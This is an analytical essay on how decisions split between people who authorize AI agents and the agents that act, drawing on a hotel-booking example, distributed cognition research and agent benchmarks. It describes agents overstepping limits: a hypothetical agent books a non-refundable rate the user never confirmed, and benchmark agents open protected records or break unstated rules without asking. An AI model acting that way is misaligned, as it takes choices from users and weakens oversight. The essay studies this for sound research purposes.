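# Who Decides When Humans Authorize and AI Agents Execute

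## Authorization, execution and the choices left open

An AI agent is software that carries out a task for someone by taking actions, such as searching websites, editing files, filling in forms, sending messages and spending money. A single request often takes dozens of steps. A person usually gives the agent its task and may have to approve consequential actions before the agent takes them. But the agent often makes other choices along the way that the person never mentioned and may never have noticed. In those cases, describing the result as a human decision that a machine carried out covers only part of what happened.

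Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how much independence they require. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses a wide definition: a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and acts in an environment. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires an agent to make plans, adapt as it works through steps with uncertain outcomes, and do all this "with little to no human oversight". The wide definition fits this subject better because a system that waits for a person to click is under at least nominal human oversight, and it is an open question how much oversight that click provides.

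The agent acts through tools, which are ordinary software such as a hotel search or a payment form. Its user is whoever issues the first request. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. Much of the trouble with instructions arises because the user writes them before the first turn, when nobody knows what the agent will find in later turns.

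### From instruction to result

A typical task has six steps. The user gives an instruction, the agent interprets it by turning loose wording into something a search can use, and the agent forms a plan. The agent then makes a proposal, the user confirms or refuses, and the agent executes if the user confirms. Real systems are less orderly. Some agents never show a plan, some ask for confirmation five times and others never ask, and interpretation continues until the task ends.

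Authorization is a human act that permits a task, plan or action to go ahead. Giving an instruction or pressing Confirm can be such an act. A person can also authorize a rule instead of each single action, as institutions already do with their staff. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) formalizes this for agents as a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that pass all four of its tests (semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional). Inside the envelope the agent acts on its own, at the edge it has to ask, and outside it has to abstain or pass the matter up. Often the agent can only estimate whether an action passes, because the tests rest on natural language or on a model's judgment. The paper therefore also requires the probability of passing to reach a threshold that never falls as the action gets more severe. An agent with authority to book quiet hotels thus has to judge for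 itself whether that authority covers a particular hotel.

Execution consists of the steps the agent takes after authorization, including choices nobody specified. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue in *Babysitting AI Agents* that a user who delegates a task also hands over considerable discretion. They call this unavoidable because people delegate in high-level language and do not define exactly how the agent should do the work. The agent interprets the request, plans, picks its actions and decides how to report what it did. The reporting matters because the user learns about the agent's choices largely from the agent.

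An instruction is underspecified when it is ambiguous or lacks information that the agent needs to carry it out as the user intended. An open choice is one that affects the outcome but that the authorization did not settle. An authorization can also leave open who may make which decisions. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that users often specify the outcome they want far more explicitly than how authority is divided along the way. They imagine a personal assistant that organizes someone's busy week. It may be fine for the assistant to move a routine appointment without asking but not to cancel an important meeting, and the user has not told it which changes need approval.

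These questions predate software. In *Administrative Behavior*, a classic of organization theory first published fifty years earlier, Simon (1997) objected to the idea that deciding ends once an organization has set its general purpose. A machine gunner whose major has given him a position and an objective still has decisions to make. Simon used "decision" for any process, conscious or not, that narrows the many possible actions down to the one that happens, so even a typist's reflexive keystroke counts. In that sense, an AI agent decides things all the time, whether or not it thinks.

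Simon's sense is too broad for questions of control, because a default setting or a sort order can narrow the options while nobody weighs anything. The locus of judgment is a narrower idea, namely the step at which a weighing of reasons settled a given choice, and the party that did the weighing. Locating it doesn't require deciding whether a language model weighs reasons in the full human sense, only whether the comparison that settled the choice took place in the model's processing or in the user's head. The locus may lie with someone other than the party who performed the step. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) distinguishes the two with a sequence in which an AI generates text, a person reads it, and the person submits it. One person may judge the text by independent criteria while another adopts the criteria the AI supplied, and the two cases look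 the same from outside.

Confirmation, a yes-or-no response to one proposal, also needs a separate name from selection, the choice of one option from several. The aviation site SKYbrary reproduces a scale of automation levels in which the computer suggests many ways to do the task at level 2, recommends one at level 4, and executes that one at level 5 if the human approves. The human therefore selects at level 2 and confirms at level 5.

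*A2H* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that need to reach a person, and one of its worked examples includes both a human choice and a human authorization. An agent repairing a crashed service finds two possible configuration files and cannot tell which is active. It asks an engineer, Bob, who picks the production file and so gives the agent information it lacked. The agent then needs to restart the production cluster, and it halts until Bob approves. His approval may give it only permission.

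### The hotel booking

A manager attending a conference asks an agent for "a quiet hotel near the venue under 200 euros". The agent searches 240 hotels and finds 32 within the price limit. To rank them, it has to decide what "near" and "quiet" mean. It interprets "near" as within one kilometre of the venue and "quiet" as having few noise complaints in guest reviews. It proposes one hotel at 184 euros a night on a flexible rate, which allows free cancellation. The manager presses Confirm. Before the booking goes through, the flexible rate sells out, and the agent books the same room at a non-refundable rate of 161 euros.

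The case is hypothetical, but companies are building such products. *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (Corry, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Google had begun limited testing of hotel booking by agents with users in the United States. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026), from September 2026, describes an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

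The manager's three conditions are of different kinds. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences that a person can state in advance as explicit constraints from those that a person constructs by looking at options, reflecting or living with the result. It also considers whether a machine can check the outcome. The manager can state "under 200 euros" in advance and a machine can check it, once it is clear whether the price includes city tax. A machine can also check whether a hotel is within a kilometre, but the manager realises that by "near" she meant an easy walk only when she sees that the route crosses a motorway. "Quiet" is harder to specify and to check. Guest reviews provide evidence about noise, but the manager may have meant a room away from the lift or a street without bars.

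These are the choices that shaped the booking, and who settled each:

| Choice | Step | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Which 240 hotels the search covers | Before the instruction | The developer and the booking platform |
| A ceiling of 200 euros | Instruction | The manager |
| What "near" means | Interpretation | The agent |
| What "quiet" means | Interpretation | The agent |
| How much extra distance a quieter hotel is worth | Plan | The agent |
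| Which of the 32 hotels to propose | Proposal | The agent |
| Whether to accept that hotel | Confirmation | The manager |
| Flexible or non-refundable terms | Confirmation | The manager's click, without her knowledge |
| What to do once the flexible rate is gone | Execution | The agent |

The manager made part of the decision, since her price limit ruled out 208 hotels and she could have refused the proposal. But the agent removed 31 of the 32 hotels that met her limit, based on interpretations of "near" and "quiet" that she never saw.

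Even the first row involves a selection. PYMNTS's *AI Travel Agents Give Hotels a New Guest to Impress* (2026) opens with almost the same request, for a quiet hotel near the water, and the assistant recommends the hotel "whose information it can read". A guesthouse might suit the manager perfectly but be left out of the ranking because it publishes its prices only as a photograph of a printed card.

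Some entries under "the agent" may also belong to somebody else. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that developers bury decisions about an agent's authority inside prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. Suppose the developer had written standing instructions for the agent to take the next cheapest rate whenever a rate disappears. Then the developer made the decision in the last row of the table months before the manager typed anything, and the agent merely applied the rule. The manager would see the same booking either way. If the flexible rate appeared in the proposal only because the search tool happened to list it first, that choice had no locus of judgment.

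### Three ways a confirmation can involve selection

In the most familiar case, the agent selects before asking. The manager sees one hotel and a Confirm button. She knows the agent chose the hotel from a larger set, and she can reject it, but she cannot compare it with the other 31 because they are not on the screen. Simon described the same relation between people. An executive who delegates a decision about file cabinets to a secretary, and accepts the recommendation without re-examining its merits, is accepting the secretary's authority. The executive keeps formal authority, the recognized right to decide, but the secretary now has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision. Such a shift need not be a problem, since the manager may have used an agent precisely to avoid reading 32 listings.

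A confirmation can also settle a choice that the human did not know was open. The hotel sells the room at two rates with different terms, but the proposal displays only one price. Nobody has committed to either rate until the manager clicks. Her click commits her to the flexible rate, though she never considered the terms and believes she has chosen only a hotel. The border with the previous case is not perfectly sharp, since the agent may have chosen which rate to display. The practical difference is that the manager knows there were other hotels and could ask to see them, but she does not know there is another rate to ask about.

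The agent can also make a choice after the manager clicks to confirm. When the flexible rate sells out, it could stop, ask again, look for a flexible room elsewhere, or take the non-refundable rate. It takes the non-refundable rate, which still meets every condition in the original instruction. The hotel is as near and as quiet as before, and the price is lower. But the manager confirmed one booking and got another, and if her conference moves by a week she loses the money.

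Payment systems already treat this situation in two ways. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, has a direct mode in which the user sees and approves the finished checkout, and a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the checkout's contents) ties the approval to that checkout. In the autonomous mode, the user approves a set of constraints and leaves. The agent then assembles a checkout and signs it with its own key, and the merchant's software verifies that the checkout meets the constraints. The non-refundable room would fail in direct mode because it is a different checkout from the one the manager approved. It would pass in autonomous mode, because 161 is less than 200, unless the manager had known that the terms were open and listed free cancellation among her constraints.

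FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) describes a live flight purchase of the strict kind, which Travelport, Mastercard and two other firms completed as a demonstration in November 2026. The traveller approved a specific booking and amount, and Mastercard's system tied the transaction to that approval. The payment fails if the transaction doesn't match the approval, and any further purchase needs a new approval from the cardholder. Under that arrangement, the agent in the hotel case would have had to go back to the manager before switching rates.

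A log would read "approved by a human" in all three cases, and also if the manager had spent an hour comparing all 32 hotels and chosen one herself. Under the classification in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a mandatory sign-off is a gate, a human step without which the process produces no result, however routine the sign-off has become. (A veto, by contrast, is a power to stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself.) So the log correctly shows that the manager's click was necessary, but it doesn't show whether she weighed anything, whether she knew which choices were open, or whether the agent booked what she confirmed.

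The gap matters because organizations can offer such entries as evidence of human control. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to imply that a system is safe, with too little examination of what human oversight means. They call this practice humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

Better records would solve part of the problem. AP2 keeps signed copies of the approval and the receipt, which the parties to a dispute can use as evidence of what the user saw. If the manager contests the 161 euros, such a record could settle whether she approved a non-refundable room, but it would not show why the agent offered her that hotel out of the 32.

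## How distributed cognition studies trace a decision

An approval log records one human step. To find out who made the other choices in a task, an investigator has to follow the task through every person and tool that handled it. Distributed cognition, which studies thinking as a process spread over people, tools and records, offered a way to do this long before AI agents existed. The approach grew out of the time that cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins spent on the navigation bridges of United States Navy ships in the 1980s. His *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats the whole navigation team as the system that computes the ship's position, and each sailor's mind as only part of that system.

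Close to land, a ship's navigation team works out the ship's position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how up to ten people share the work. Two lookouts sight landmarks through a telescopic device and report the compass bearings over an intercom. A recorder writes the bearings in a log, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart. Three lines form a small triangle, and the ship is somewhere inside it. Nobody on the team is aware of everything happening at once. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, quotes an earlier description by Hutchins in which each conversion of the information from one form to another is "a trivial task for the person who performs it", although the tasks together, done in the right order, compute the position.

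In this approach, a representation is anything that carries information about the task, such as a number in the log, a spoken bearing or a line on the chart. Computation means passing information from one representation to the next, whether or not the next one is in someone's head. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) describes three ways thinking can be spread: among the members of a group, between people and the material things around them, and over time, so that what someone did earlier changes the nature of a later task. A developer's standing instructions to an agent are an example of thinking spread over time.

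### A crew's landing speeds

An airliner's wing suits fast flight and can't hold the aircraft up at landing speed unless the crew changes its shape by extending slats from the front edge and flaps from the back. Each wing shape has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight, as does the right speed for touching down. A crew that gets these speeds wrong can crash. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins follows these speeds through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. His stylized account draws on an airline's operations manual and more than a hundred flights that he observed from the cockpit.

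The crew starts preparing the speeds about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while it still has time to spare. One pilot flies, and the other, whom the manuals call the pilot not flying, looks up the speeds. An instrument shows the aircraft's weight, 121,600 pounds in Hutchins's drawing. The pilot not flying takes a booklet with one card for every 2,000 pounds and opens it at 122,000, which hides the other cards. That card lists a minimum speed of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 knots with only the slats out, and lower speeds for each flap setting. Hutchins describes the weight as a filter on the booklet and points out that a pilot who selects the correct weight "can't help but select the correct speeds".

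The pilot not flying then posts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of an airspeed dial. Ten to fifteen minutes later, the aircraft slows down. When the needle comes near a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle. By then neither pilot has to recall or calculate a number, because they can see how close the needle is to the marker.

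The decision to extend the slats at around 227 knots was made mostly outside the cockpit. Whoever drew up the performance tables weighed how much margin a heavy aircraft needs, and those figures hold for the aircraft's whole working life. The pilot not flying matched one number to another, which required very little judgment. The pilot flying chose when to extend the slats.

But the crew must still choose between the card's two landing speeds, 132 knots with the flaps at 28 degrees and 128 knots with the flaps at 40. In Hutchins's account, the crew selects the final flap setting at about 1,000 feet above the airfield, yet the lowest marker in his drawing is already set to 128 knots. A crew with its markers set this way had provisionally chosen 40 degrees when it set them, so someone who watched only the final approach would date the choice too late.

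The same trace shows how a mistake would affect later steps. If the pilot opens the booklet at the wrong weight, both pilots can do everything else perfectly and still fly at the wrong speeds. The posted card guards against this because it shows the weight as well as the speeds and normally sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can compare the two weights at any time. Hutchins therefore calls the card a memory for a decision as well as a memory for speeds. The manager in the hotel case has no such card for checking how the agent interpreted "near".

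### A procedure for tracing choices

The cockpit study can serve as a pattern for tracing other processes:

1. Choose the unit of analysis, meaning the set of people, tools and records to study. It should take in anything that could have changed the outcome by being different.
2. List the representations that carry the task, including those that exist only briefly, such as a spoken number or a search query.
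3. Follow each change of form and note who or what made it.
4. Mark where alternatives disappear. At each change of form, ask what else could have come out of the same input, and what ruled it out.

The last step goes beyond Hutchins, who wanted to know how a crew gets its speeds right and had no reason to ask who chose them. His cases also have correct answers, since a ship is in one place and a given weight has one set of safe speeds. Ruling out the alternatives therefore mostly requires accuracy. Booking a hotel involves taste, so two sensible people could apply the manager's three conditions and book different hotels.

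For the hotel, suppose that 11 of the 32 affordable hotels lie within a kilometre of the venue, and that three of those have few noise complaints. The trace then looks like this:

| Form the task takes | Who or what produces it | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request | The manager | Any hotel she would call quiet, near and affordable |
| Search results | The booking platform | 240 hotels |
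| Results under 200 euros | The manager's limit, which the agent applies | 32 hotels |
| Results within one kilometre | The agent's reading of "near" | 11 hotels |
| Results with few noise complaints | The agent's reading of "quiet" | 3 hotels |
| Proposal | The agent's ranking | 1 hotel, at either of two rates |
| Click on Confirm | The manager | The flexible rate at that hotel |
| Booking | The agent | The non-refundable rate at that hotel |

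The findings depend heavily on the unit of analysis. An investigator who studies only the manager and the agent will take the 240 hotels as given. Including the platform brings in the hotels that it doesn't list or can't read, and including the guests who wrote the reviews brings in whatever made them complain. The unit has no natural boundary. A hotel owner with a grievance against the platform would want a wider one than the platform would, so an investigator should say where the boundary is and why.

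Tracing these changes of form can also reveal a preference that nobody had. The agent turns "quiet" into a count of noise complaints, which favours places with few reviews. A guesthouse with 40 reviews will usually have fewer complaints than a large hotel with 2,000, even if the guesthouse is noisier. Converting the word to a number was enough to create this preference, without the manager asking for it or anyone weighing it.

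Some of these steps are easier to observe than others. Hutchins argued that a cockpit is in one respect easier to study than a mind, because many of its representations are visible. The same is largely true of an agent if its developer records its searches and their results. An investigator could find the kilometre limit in a search query, and researchers have begun to automate this kind of attribution. The agent's comparison of the last three hotels is harder to recover because it took place inside the model, and anything the agent writes about it afterwards is another representation it produced rather than a direct record of the comparison.

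Organization theorists had a related idea much earlier. Hutchins credits March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) with opening up the study of organizations as cognitive systems, and Simon had laid the groundwork in *Administrative Behavior*. Simon treats a decision as a conclusion drawn from factual premises about how the world is and value premises about what is worth having. In an organization, many people supply these premises, and the person who formally decides may have supplied very few of them.

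In the hotel case, the manager supplied the value premises that quiet, nearness and price all matter. Past guests supplied factual premises about noise, and the platform supplied the prices. The agent supplied a value premise of its own when it decided how much extra distance a quieter hotel is worth. Simon's account includes contributions that a count of surviving hotels would miss. A guest who wrote "lovely, but the bins go out at five" eliminated no hotels but gave the agent a reason that may have moved one below another. An investigator can list everything the agent read, but the list alone won't show which premises affected the ranking.

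### Radiologists with AI tools

Two recent projects apply distributed cognition to work with AI. In *Distributed Cognition and Human-AI Delegation in Knowledge Work*, S. G. and Lyytinen (2025) ask how radiologists delegate parts of a diagnosis to AI tools. For this ethnography, they spent 15 months in a hospital radiology department with 250 radiologists in the American Midwest. They observed reading rooms in four specialties for more than 50 hours, recorded over 13 hours of longer interviews, and spoke informally with more than 20 radiologists.

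Radiologists already worked from several representations, including the images, the patient's record and earlier scans. The AI tools added alerts, heatmaps and on-screen widgets. S. G. and Lyytinen found that these additions changed what radiologists attended to before they had properly begun reading a scan. One radiologist described how the AI's result flashes up first and said, "I start the scan biased already." The tools were also erratic, sometimes making an impressive call and then missing an obvious fracture, so radiologists had to keep judging which representation to believe.

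On this account, radiologists build and revise their trust in the AI case by case as they check its results, and this trust makes delegation possible. Checking was easier with some tools than with others, largely depending on whether the radiologist could access another representation of the same finding. This resembles the cockpit, where the card and the weight display are close together. Experience mattered too. The researchers saw junior radiologists wait for the AI to confirm a reading, and saw others meet resistance for having trusted it. Two signed reports could therefore look alike even though one radiologist had decided from the images and the other had waited for the AI.

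The evidence is only suggestive, because the paper is a short account of ongoing work in one department and doesn't measure how often an AI result changed a diagnosis. A later, fuller paper from the same project, *Invisible Labor of Argumentation* (S. G. and Lyytinen, 2026), draws on 16 months of observation and covers 17 AI models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Some sorted urgent cases, while others supported a diagnosis or gave a second opinion. The models often produced a claim without the grounds for it or the considerations against it, so radiologists had to reconstruct the missing argument, compare it with other evidence, judge it and fit it into their own reading. S. G. and Lyytinen call this argumentation labor and note that the liability falls disproportionately on the professionals. The locus of judgment stays with the radiologist only if she does this work, but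 she is exposed to the liability even when she has no time for it.

### An agent that organizes seminars

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used distributed cognition to design DoubleAgents, a system that helps someone organize a series of talks. The job involves weeks of emailing busy people, chasing those who don't answer and fitting everyone into the available dates. An AI agent tracks who has replied and proposes the next step. It follows policies written in plain language, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered messages. A dashboard shows the calendar, assignments and emails, and the user reviews the agent's plans, actions and drafts.

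When a speaker's reply falls outside the policies, the system stops and asks the organizer. In the paper's walkthrough, a professor wants to give her talk over Zoom, which no policy covers. The organizer, a doctoral student named Lee, types that Zoom is allowed. The system answers the professor and adds a general rule to its policies, so the agent can agree to later Zoom requests from other speakers without consulting Lee.

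A trace of that later email would lead back to Lee, much as a speed on the dial leads back to the card. But the people who drew up the speed tables meant them to cover every landing, whereas Lee answered a question about one professor and the system turned his answer into a rule for everybody. He might well have told a fellow student to come in person. So Lee decided the professor's case, but the choice to generalize from it belongs largely to the system's design, unless Lee read the new rule and agreed with it.

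A written policy also has no effect unless the agent retrieves it at the right moment. Long and colleagues tested retrieval on 30 situations from their user study, comparing the policies the agent retrieved with those users had approved. The best version scored 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, where missing and unnecessary policies both lower the score. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the system correctly judged 93 percent of the time whether a message fell outside the policies and needed the user. A user could therefore write a clear rule and still have the agent act on a different one, though the approval step gives her a chance to notice.

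Long and colleagues also had ten people use the system on two consecutive days to schedule four simulated speakers. On a seven-point scale, average comfort with letting the system plan rose from roughly 5 to 6.5, and comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. Comfort with letting it send emails as well was much lower, rising from about 3 to 4.3. For emails asking a speaker to clarify something, comfort with sending barely changed. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan and the policies. Two organizers then used the system for three real events over periods of 4 to 12 days, and kept the right to approve every action.

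All ten participants were young, came from one university community and used generative AI daily, and the study had no comparison group using another tool. The ratings measure how people felt about delegating, not whether they settled the choices they cared about. Still, the participants chose sensibly what to delegate. They were most willing to hand over steps that a policy or template had largely settled, and they kept the steps where somebody still had to work out what the question was.

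### Whether a distributed system has a locus of decision

If each change of form is trivial and nobody oversees the whole, asking who decided may be like asking which sailor computed the ship's position. The sociologist Bruno Latour drew roughly this conclusion in his review of the book. On his reading, thinking is a property of the navigation team, and it makes no sense for any one sailor to say "I compute". Blomberg says more cautiously that the systems distributed cognition studies often have "no clear locus of control" belonging to any one person. On this view, it would be equally mistaken to say that the manager or the agent decided on the hotel. The whole arrangement of manager, agent, platform and reviews produced the booking, and there would be nothing more to find out about who decided.

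Philosophers disagree about how much of this to accept. Blomberg reports the view of Ronald Giere, who agrees that the team and its instruments form a distributed cognitive system but holds that only the plotter and perhaps one or two others know the ship's position. Blomberg thinks that anyone who offers distributed cognition as a theory of the human mind is under pressure to treat some of these systems as agents, which many people will find hard to believe. He sees no such problem for someone who only wants to understand how a workplace handles information. Tracing a hotel booking has only this more modest aim, so it doesn't require that the manager and her software together have a mind.

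Particular choices within a process can also be traced to a specific step even when the process has no overall decider. No single sailor computes the ship's position, but somebody picks the landmarks, and different landmarks would give different lines on the chart. In the hotel search, the one-kilometre limit was introduced when the agent turned a sentence into a filter, and changing only that number would change the list. We can therefore identify who set the limit, even though there may be no single answer to who decided on the hotel.

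How far this reply applies depends on how the parts of the system are connected. Blomberg discusses a proposal by the philosopher John Haugeland to divide a system into components at the points where they exchange little information through well-defined channels. The ship's telephone circuit is such a point. It carries bearings as short numbers, so a lookout's contribution is easy to tell from the plotter's. A Confirm button carries even less, only a yes or a no. The contributions would be harder to separate if the manager and the agent had exchanged forty messages about neighbourhoods, with her preferences forming in response to what it showed her and its suggestions adapting to her remarks. By the end she may want a courtyard room because the agent happened to mention courtyards. Even with a time for every message, an investigator could be unable to say whose preference that was.

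The reply also has a problem when two rules would each have removed the same option. A hotel 1.4 kilometres away with many noise complaints breaks both rules, so relaxing only one would not bring it back. The table attributes its removal to the distance rule only because the agent applied that rule first. The agent set both limits in this case, so the responsible party is clear. If the developer had set the distance limit and the agent the noise limit, there would be no single responsible party to name.

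An influence can also change the result without removing any alternatives. A radiologist who sees an alert before she looks at the scan can still reach any diagnosis she could have reached without it. The procedure would therefore attribute the whole diagnosis to her, even if the alert determined where she looked. Detecting that kind of influence takes an experiment in which radiologists read comparable scans with and without the alert.

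## How agents settle what an instruction leaves open

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on instructions by writing a complete task, removing one piece, and seeing how an agent handles the gap.

An agent that notices a choice its instructions leave open can ask the user, guess what she would want, accept its tool's default, or stop. Who decides depends on which of these it does. If the agent asks, the user decides, but only on what the agent thought to ask about. If it guesses, the agent decides. If it accepts a default, the decision belongs to whoever set that default, perhaps a booking site that adds breakfast to every order. If it stops, the choice stays open and the hotel isn't booked. An agent that overlooks the choice will still settle it without anyone having considered the options, because the booking form needs some value.

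### Ambiguity, missing information and false assumptions

An instruction is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings. For example, "near the venue" could mean within a kilometre or within ten minutes on foot. Information is missing when the instruction omits something the agent needs, such as which nights the manager will stay. The distinction isn't sharp, since "near" could also be described as lacking a number. The practical difference is that the agent can't submit a booking without dates, but it can proceed with any one reading of "near".

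An authorization can also rest on a false assumption. Suppose the organizers have moved the conference across town and the manager hasn't heard. Her instruction is clear and complete, but it gives the old address. If the agent asks what she means by "near the venue", she will confidently describe the wrong building. The agent can discover the mistake only if it finds evidence that conflicts with what she told it, such as a new address on the conference website. It then has to decide whether to believe the evidence, believe the manager, or show her the conflict.

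### Removing information from a task

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as compiling a sales report, scheduling a meeting and setting folder permissions. One version is complete. The other six each alter the goal (the result the user wants), the context (the files and sources the agent needs) or the constraints (the limits on what the agent may do), so that only one of these is ambiguous or missing. For example, one complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location.

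They tested DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each model ran inside four different harnesses, a harness being the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls. With three runs of every combination, this came to 20,160 runs. The researchers scored each run against the complete version of its task, whatever the agent had been able to read. Completion means that the agent did the intended work, compliance means that it kept to the intended constraints, and success requires both. With complete instructions, agents completed 77.0 percent of runs, complied in 98.7 percent and succeeded in 76.5 percent. The other six conditions came out as follows, where "asked" is the share of runs in which the agent requested information or permission at least once:

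| What the instruction lacked | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

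Agents asked most often when the goal was missing and they could do little else that was useful, but even then they asked in fewer than a third of runs. They asked least often about missing constraints, plausibly because agents tend to ask when a gap blocks their work, and a missing prohibition doesn't block it. Without the constraints, they finished about as many tasks as with complete instructions, but usually broke the intended rules.

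The zero in the last row is less serious than it appears. In the meeting task, the complete request prohibits opening certain protected records. The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition and suggests using any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". An agent that then opened the records broke a rule it had never seen, and the user had come close to inviting it to do so. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because it still warns agents against retrieving clearly secret material, though the tool descriptions present the protected records as part of the submission process. Across the tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents broke the intended rules in 53 percent of runs and asked in about 6 percent.

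Completion figures for missing goals are low partly because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly asked and waited counts as not having completed the task. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average of three runs on the complete version of the task by the same model in the same harness. This raises success with missing goals from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. Success with missing constraints reaches only 3.2 percent, because so few agents asked. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user would supply everything missing and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

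In many unfinished runs, the agent never asked a question. With GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal ended unfinished but without a violation. The agent had asked for information in 55 of those runs but not in the other 57.

Whether an agent asks the user depends heavily on the harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 percent of its underspecified runs in the NullClaw harness but in only 3.0 percent in OpenClaw. Whoever built the harness therefore had a large part in deciding whether the user would be consulted, perhaps without realizing it. All of these rates may also understate how often agents ask when a person is at the keyboard. The Codex harness, for instance, ran in a non-interactive mode with approval requests switched off.

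Agents given the same instruction did not reliably produce the same result. With complete instructions, 85.0 percent of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three tries, and 67.0 percent succeeded every time. With ambiguous goals, 39.7 percent succeeded at least once and only 10.8 percent every time. Some of that variation is ordinary unreliability, but the gap between the two rates is much wider with ambiguous goals, which suggests that agents often interpreted the same goal differently from one run to the next. If so, the manager could send the same request twice and, by chance, get results based on two different ideas of "quiet".

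### When the agent gets an answer

In *AmbiBench*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents question a simulated user, played by GPT-5, who knew the full request and would answer reasonable questions about it. The 240 tasks use 25 phone apps and come at four levels of clarity. A detailed instruction lists the steps to take, and a standard one states every requirement but leaves the steps to the agent. If the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice, the incomplete instruction is to order a Filet-O-Fish meal, and the ambiguous one is to order a hamburger meal. (Both lack information in the sense used above; "ambiguous" here means that even the main item is missing.)

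A default can settle a choice, as it does for the ice in the order. Sun and colleagues class the ice as an implicit preference, a setting that the app hides and fills in automatically unless someone changes it. An agent that never opens the menu accepts the restaurant's default, so if anyone made a judgment about the ice, it was whoever designed the order form.

AutoGLM-9B, a phone-operating model, could not ask questions in this test. It succeeded on 65.2 percent of the detailed tasks and none of the ambiguous ones. The agents that could ask seldom made much use of questions. The best of them, Fairy, which ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, recovered an average of 17.7 percent of the missing requirements by asking, and Qwen-3-VL-8B recovered 2.4 percent. Fairy succeeded on 26.2 percent of the incomplete tasks. When the researchers disabled its questions and reran the incomplete tasks it had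 got right, Fairy failed every one, although it still met 23.8 percent of the individual requirements by guessing.

That last result is less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers chose tasks that Fairy had already solved by asking questions, and some requirements were preferences it could not have known. The models are also well behind the best of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current product would ask, although even a stronger model could not deduce that this customer dislikes ice.

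In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps agents to be told what an instruction leaves open. They rewrote the instructions in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, to make the scoring criteria explicit, and ran every task three times. The share of tasks completed on all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent for GPT-5, from 61.2 to 67.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only from 35.7 to 38.2 percent for Kimi 2.5.

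In another arrangement, the agent could retry a failed task up to five times, and after each failure a simulated user explained how the work differed from what was expected. GPT-5 then completed 63.2 percent of tasks on all three runs, Claude 70.6 percent and Kimi 63.4 percent. Some of the gain came from having more attempts. With retries but no explanation, the rates were 55.7, 66.8 and 49.6 percent respectively, so the explanation added about 4 points for Claude and 14 for Kimi.

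None of these agents had to notice a gap or think of a question. The researchers drew the clarifications from the scoring scripts, and the simulated user also had information about the scoring. A real user rarely has such a precise idea of what she wants before she sees a result. The experiment shows that ambiguity causes a fair number of failures and that the right information prevents some of them, but an agent in ordinary use would first have to work out what to ask. Whether asking is worth the interruption also depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do.

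### Questions are easier to count than silent choices

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns, each running from a user's message to the agent's next halt, and had its Claude model classify why the agent had stopped itself. In 35 percent of these stops, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21 percent, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent, to request credentials or access in 12 percent, and to get approval for an action in 11 percent.

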